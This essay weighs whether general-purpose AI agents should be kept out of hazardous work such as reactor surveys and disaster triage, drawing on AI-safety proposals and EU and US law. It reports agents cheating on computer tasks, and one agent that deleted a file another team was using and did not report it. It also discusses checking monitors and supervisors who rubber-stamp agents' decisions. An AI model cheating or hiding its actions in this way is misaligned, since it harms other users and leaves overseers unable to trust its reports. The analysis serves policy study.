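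In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose AI that has no goals. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the actions open to a system. They argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would deal with most of the risk of losing control. Their "Scientist AI" would explain what it observes and estimate how probable an answer is, without preferring one outcome to another.

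Such a model could also check an agent's actions before the agent takes them. Suppose a pressure reading could mean that a vessel holds either air or radioactive gas, and the evidence supports both explanations equally. Opening the valve has a 2 per cent chance of hurting someone if the vessel holds air and a 60 per cent chance if it holds radioactive gas. A model that used only the first explanation would estimate the risk at 2 per cent, but one that averaged the two would estimate it at 31 per cent and could block the action.

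This check has two weaknesses at a disaster site. First, it blocks an action when the probability of harm passes a fixed threshold, even though leaving the valve shut may be worse. People could correct for that by asking the model how likely harm is under each choice. The second weakness is harder to fix. Bengio and colleagues want the checking model to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so a robot that has lost its communications link would have to run both onboard.

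They worry less about narrow agents. They write that people might operate a system safely if its abilities are limited enough, especially if it can only act within its specialised domain, such as driving a car. But they warn that several narrow agents could still collude.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, object only to the highest level on a five-level scale of AI autonomy. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second-highest level, a "multi-step agent" decides which functions to use, when and how, but people decide which functions exist. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code beyond the limits people have set. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to keep some human control instead. They also list bomb disposal and work in hazardous environments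 among the possible benefits of robotic agents.

On this scale, a robot that chooses from ready-made skills is acceptable. The models that did best at controlling Artificial Analysis' simulated humanoid are a harder case because they wrote their own control programs. Testing each program before it runs could keep such a model below the top level. That is practical during a month of preparation but much less practical inside a burning building.

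All four proposals therefore classify systems by kind, and none would bar general-purpose agents from any domain. A restriction by domain would have to be inferred from remarks in two of them. Aguirre lists life-and-death decisions among those that may be inappropriate to automate, and would extend existing law to cover them. Mitchell and colleagues call human judgement essential, "particularly for high-stakes decisions".

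### The argument for a restriction by domain

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. General-purpose agents carry risks that narrow systems do not.
2. Hazardous work is high-stakes, so those risks matter more there.
3. Narrow systems are good enough for hazardous work.
4. Keeping general-purpose agents out of it would therefore cost little.

### Do agents carry risks that narrow systems do not?

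An agent that chooses its own steps can choose one that nobody would have approved. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary computer tasks ranged from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and some older models cheated much more often. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Similarly, a robot ordered to reach a far room might drag aside a cable without knowing or checking whether another robot depended on it.

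The premise is mostly right, because a general-purpose agent could fail in ways that nobody thought to test. Narrow systems also make dangerous mistakes, as PRONTO's pulse network and CERBERUS's retreat rule showed. But a narrow system does only one sort of thing, so its engineers can usually list the kinds of mistakes it might make and test for them.

The case for restricting general-purpose agents by domain is weaker than it seems. Aguirre and Bengio worry most that people will lose control of a very capable system. Such a system would be just as capable in an office or a data centre, so banning it from reactor buildings would not reduce that risk. The ban could only prevent accidents at the site, and there are other ways to prevent those, such as leaving off a robot's arm so that it cannot pull a cable whatever its software does.

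### Danger to whoever enters, and harm from a mistake

"High-stakes" can mean that a place is dangerous to enter, or that a mistake there would do great harm. The two often go together, but they point in opposite directions. Danger to whoever enters is a reason to send a robot, even a fairly unreliable one. Harm from a mistake is a reason to be careful about what controls it. In simple terms:

expected harm = D + p × H

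D is the expected harm to anyone who goes in, p is the chance of a serious mistake, and H is the harm the mistake would do. Sending a robot reduces D to nearly zero. Its software affects p, and H depends mostly on the site.

On an empty reactor floor, D is large and H is small. A robot that takes a wrong turn may be lost or block a corridor, but nobody is there to be hurt. The main danger is that it brings back wrong information. If a robot reports 3 millisieverts an hour in a room where the true rate is 300, workers who spend ten minutes there will receive 50 millisieverts instead of the 0.5 they expected. An inexpensive personal dosimeter would warn them without relying on the robot.

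A valve that contains radioactive gas is dangerous in both ways. Anyone who goes in to turn it may receive a high dose, and turning it at the wrong time could expose people far downwind, which is why the operators at Fukushima waited for the evacuation before venting. Leaving the valve shut can be just as harmful if pressure is building behind it. Staff at the German chemical plant lowered H before the robot went in by keeping everyone 200 metres away, so an explosion would have destroyed equipment but probably killed nobody. No limit on the robot's software could have lowered H as much. Evacuation is less effective against radioactive gas, which the wind can carry for many kilometres.

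Among injured people, for example after a bus crash, D may be close to zero while H is very large. A robot that marks a bleeding person as non-urgent can cause a death without touching anyone. The premise is strongest in this setting, but a slow response also does the most harm here, so a rule that delays help has a large H too.

A ban covering all hazardous work would treat these three places alike, and would be strictest where robots can help most and do the least damage.

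### Are narrow systems enough, and would a ban cost little?

The third premise holds for most of the work robots now do, provided "narrow system" includes a skilled operator with a working communications link to the robot. It fails for unfamiliar jobs in which the robot must handle objects while out of contact with its operator.

This gap does not show that a general-purpose agent would do better. Even the best model in XDOF's workbench tests failed more often than it succeeded, so a ban would have led to few deaths so far, if any. That number could rise quickly, because the models are improving fast and a ban written today might still be in force when agents are much better.

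Aguirre argues that humanity "may lose surprisingly little" by doing without the most dangerous kind of AI, because almost everyone will still be able to enjoy the benefits later. That is reasonable for scientific progress, though Aguirre concedes that slower cures for disease are a real loss. It does not apply to someone under a collapsed building, who needs help immediately. But Aguirre's claim is about systems that match or exceed the best humans at nearly everything, and very few rescues would need such a system.

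A ban would also prevent people from learning what agents can do. Responders already have reason to keep untried robots away from disasters, so if a rule also bars agents from reactor floors when there is no emergency, the agents will remain untried.

### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that limits of this kind are unstable because agents will outcompete tools. One reason is speed. When software gets faster but a person still has to approve each decision, the person becomes the slowest part. If h is the share of the time that the person takes, and the software becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by:

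1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If a person accounts for half the time a task takes, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed, and going any faster requires removing the person.

The strength of this pressure depends on h, which varies widely in hazardous work. The arm at Fukushima's unit 2 took nine years to reach the reactor, and operators' decisions took up a tiny part of that time. In bomb disposal, waiting usually does little harm. But in triage, if a robot needs a minute to examine a casualty and a person needs another minute to check the result, removing the check would double the number of people assessed.

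Branwen also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what data to collect and what to try next. Branwen reasons that an agent should never do worse than a tool, since it can always decline to act and just give advice. That holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. A robot in a damaged reactor may get one attempt, so it can hardly learn there by trial and error. It could learn in a simulated copy of the site, so the learning argument supports using agents to prepare for a mission more than it supports putting them in charge of one.

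Commercial pressure could affect rescue robots even if rescuers don't want agents. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* points out that AI companies are making their models more agent-like because customers want that. Rescue services are a small market, so if a rule confined them to a separate line of narrow software, few companies might keep it up to date. The emergency robots that Japan built after 1999 show what can happen to equipment with no regular users.

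### Delay and the shortage of operators

The most serious objection to any restriction is that delay can kill in a disaster. As an argument for general-purpose agents, this is weaker than it sounds, because hardware, training and permits delayed the robots at Fukushima in 2011 more than software did. The objection is strongest when a suitable robot is already on site and only its software prevents its use.

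Operators are scarce too. Branwen reports that the US Air Force has had great difficulty hiring and keeping drone pilots, and METI cites a possible shortage as a main reason for its reactor-floor project. Narrow autonomy already helps. One CERBERUS supervisor was responsible for four walking robots and a wheeled relay, none of which had a general-purpose model.

But one person watching many robots may stop supervising them effectively. CERBERUS's supervisor struggled to keep up with the robots' reports, and Branwen sees signs that the people overseeing military drones are starting to approve decisions automatically. Mitchell and colleagues offer a better model of human control from 1980, when American computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way and people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. A supervisor who sees only the robot's reports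 lacks such a second source of information, which the flowmeter provided at the German plant.

### Four possible rules for two jobs

A regulator could choose among at least four rules:

- **A ban in the domain.** No general-purpose model may work at a hazardous site, even to interpret images.
- **General perception with fixed goals.** A general-purpose model may recognise things and control movements, but people set the goal and the order of the steps.
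- **General agents under live supervision.** The agent chooses the steps while a person watches and can stop it.
- **An emergency exemption.** The ban applies until an authority lifts it because lives are at risk.

The table applies each of them to METI's planned survey of a reactor floor and to triage after a disaster with many casualties.

| Rule | Reactor-floor survey | Casualty triage |
|---|---|---|
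| Ban in the domain | Narrow software can probably do the round | Removes the best method for four of PRONTO's six questions |
| General perception, fixed goals | Robot can recognise unfamiliar objects but not investigate them unasked | Close to what PRONTO did in 2025 |
| General agents, live supervision | Robot can investigate a surprise while the link holds | Nobody can check every judgement in time |
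| Emergency exemption | No help, since planned work is not an emergency | Ban ends just when an untested system would do the most harm |

A ban would not hinder the reactor survey much, because the task is already narrow and the Subterranean Challenge teams managed harder routes with narrow software. METI's developers would have to give up vision-language-action models, which they may not need.

The same ban would make triage less accurate. Losing the vision-language model's 12-point lead on torso wounds would mean about six more wrong answers on that question alone among the 54 casualties of the 2026 final. Accuracy might fall further, because a strict regulator could also ban PRONTO's two alternatives, which relied on broadly trained networks too. Medics would then depend on separate detectors like Chiron's, which often returned no answer.

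Letting general models perceive but not choose goals would keep most of these benefits. It would also be easy for a medic or a nuclear engineer to understand, because people would still decide what the robot is for. But it would be hard to enforce because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, anyone can turn a question-answering model into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. A regulator would therefore have to inspect the whole system, including the program that passes the model's answers to the robot.

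Live supervision suits an empty reactor building better than a field of casualties. On the reactor floor, an agent that noticed a fresh leak could go closer and film it, and a supervisor would have time to object. If the link dropped, the robot would need a simple rule for coming back, because stopping where it was could strand it. In the triage case, a supervisor who spent 20 seconds on each of 54 casualties would need 18 minutes. Someone with severe bleeding needs treatment within five minutes, and by then the supervisor would have checked only 15 people. The supervisor could check a sample, or only the people marked as non-urgent or dead, but the agent would then be making most of the decisions.

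An emergency exemption may be the worst of the four proposals for triage. Every mass-casualty disaster would qualify, so the ban would not apply when it mattered. Before such a disaster, nobody could have used the system on real call-outs, and its operators would have had little practice. The exemption would be much more useful if rescuers could train with the system in mock-ups and exercises.

General perception with fixed goals is the best of these rules for both jobs at present. There is also a good case for allowing supervised agents on the empty reactor floor now, because their mistakes would mostly damage or destroy robots and would show how reliable the agents are. The rule can be looser there, even though the floor is much more dangerous to enter, because a mistake could do less harm.

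### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates partly by use and partly by kind of system. It bans a few practices, none of which has much to do with disaster robots, and lists other uses as "high-risk". Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep records, and design the system so that people can oversee it, override its output and stop it. The Act does not forbid general-purpose models or agents in high-risk uses, but companies that develop general-purpose models have separate duties.

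The Act's high-risk list includes systems that triage emergency patients, sort emergency calls, or set priorities for sending out police, firefighters and medical aid. Software like that of the Triage Challenge teams would therefore be high-risk if a European ambulance service used it, whether it relied on a vision-language model or on a network of medical rules.

The list also covers AI in critical infrastructure, but only where it serves as a safety component in running digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A robot that surveys a shut-down reactor probably falls outside this entry, since the plant supplies no power and the robot is not one of its safety components. Chemical plants are not on the list. The drafters seem to have been concerned with the harm a failure would do to the public, which is closer to H than to D.

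The Act also lets a national authority allow a high-risk system into use before its conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. If there is a specific and imminent threat to people's lives, civil protection authorities can start using the system and request permission during or after its use. If permission is refused, they have to stop at once and discard the results. Discarding the results makes little sense for triage, since medics will already have acted on them.

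These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. Aguirre notes that the Act exempts military AI, so a battlefield version of the same triage robot would not be covered.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closer to limiting agents. It covers machines that work with some autonomy and whose behaviour evolves through learning. Their control systems must not make them act beyond a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. This resembles Drexler's bounded service. A manufacturer could easily define the task as "surveying this floor", but would find "dealing with whatever has gone wrong" much harder to justify. Lawyers may disagree over whether a model that stops learning once on sale still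 counts as evolving.

The regulation requires self-driving mobile machines to have, where relevant, a function that lets a supervisor follow and stop them remotely. The machines must not be able to operate when this function is inactive. Read literally, this would have prohibited CERBERUS's robots from exploring underground for several minutes without a communications link. The regulation exempts machinery for nuclear installations if compliance could undermine nuclear safety, but it has no such exemption for collapsed buildings. Although this rule does not mention general-purpose AI, it could restrict rescue robots more than the AI Act does.

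### The American bills

The US AI bills of late 2026 do not appear to set different rules for different uses of AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, none of which was law in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison describes rules about how companies develop, test and release these models, but none that depends on whether a model is used in a reactor or an office.

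Earlier drafts made similar distinctions. July's FRONTIER Act scaled its duties to the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A June proposal left most deployers outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). Deployers are the organisations that put AI to use, which would include a fire service.

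The draft SAFE AI Act never mentions disaster response but could still affect it, because the bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an agent steered a rescue robot into an injured person, the company behind the model might have to pay, although it had no part in the rescue. Some companies might respond by forbidding rescue services to use their models, which would amount to a ban in this field even though no legislator had voted for one.
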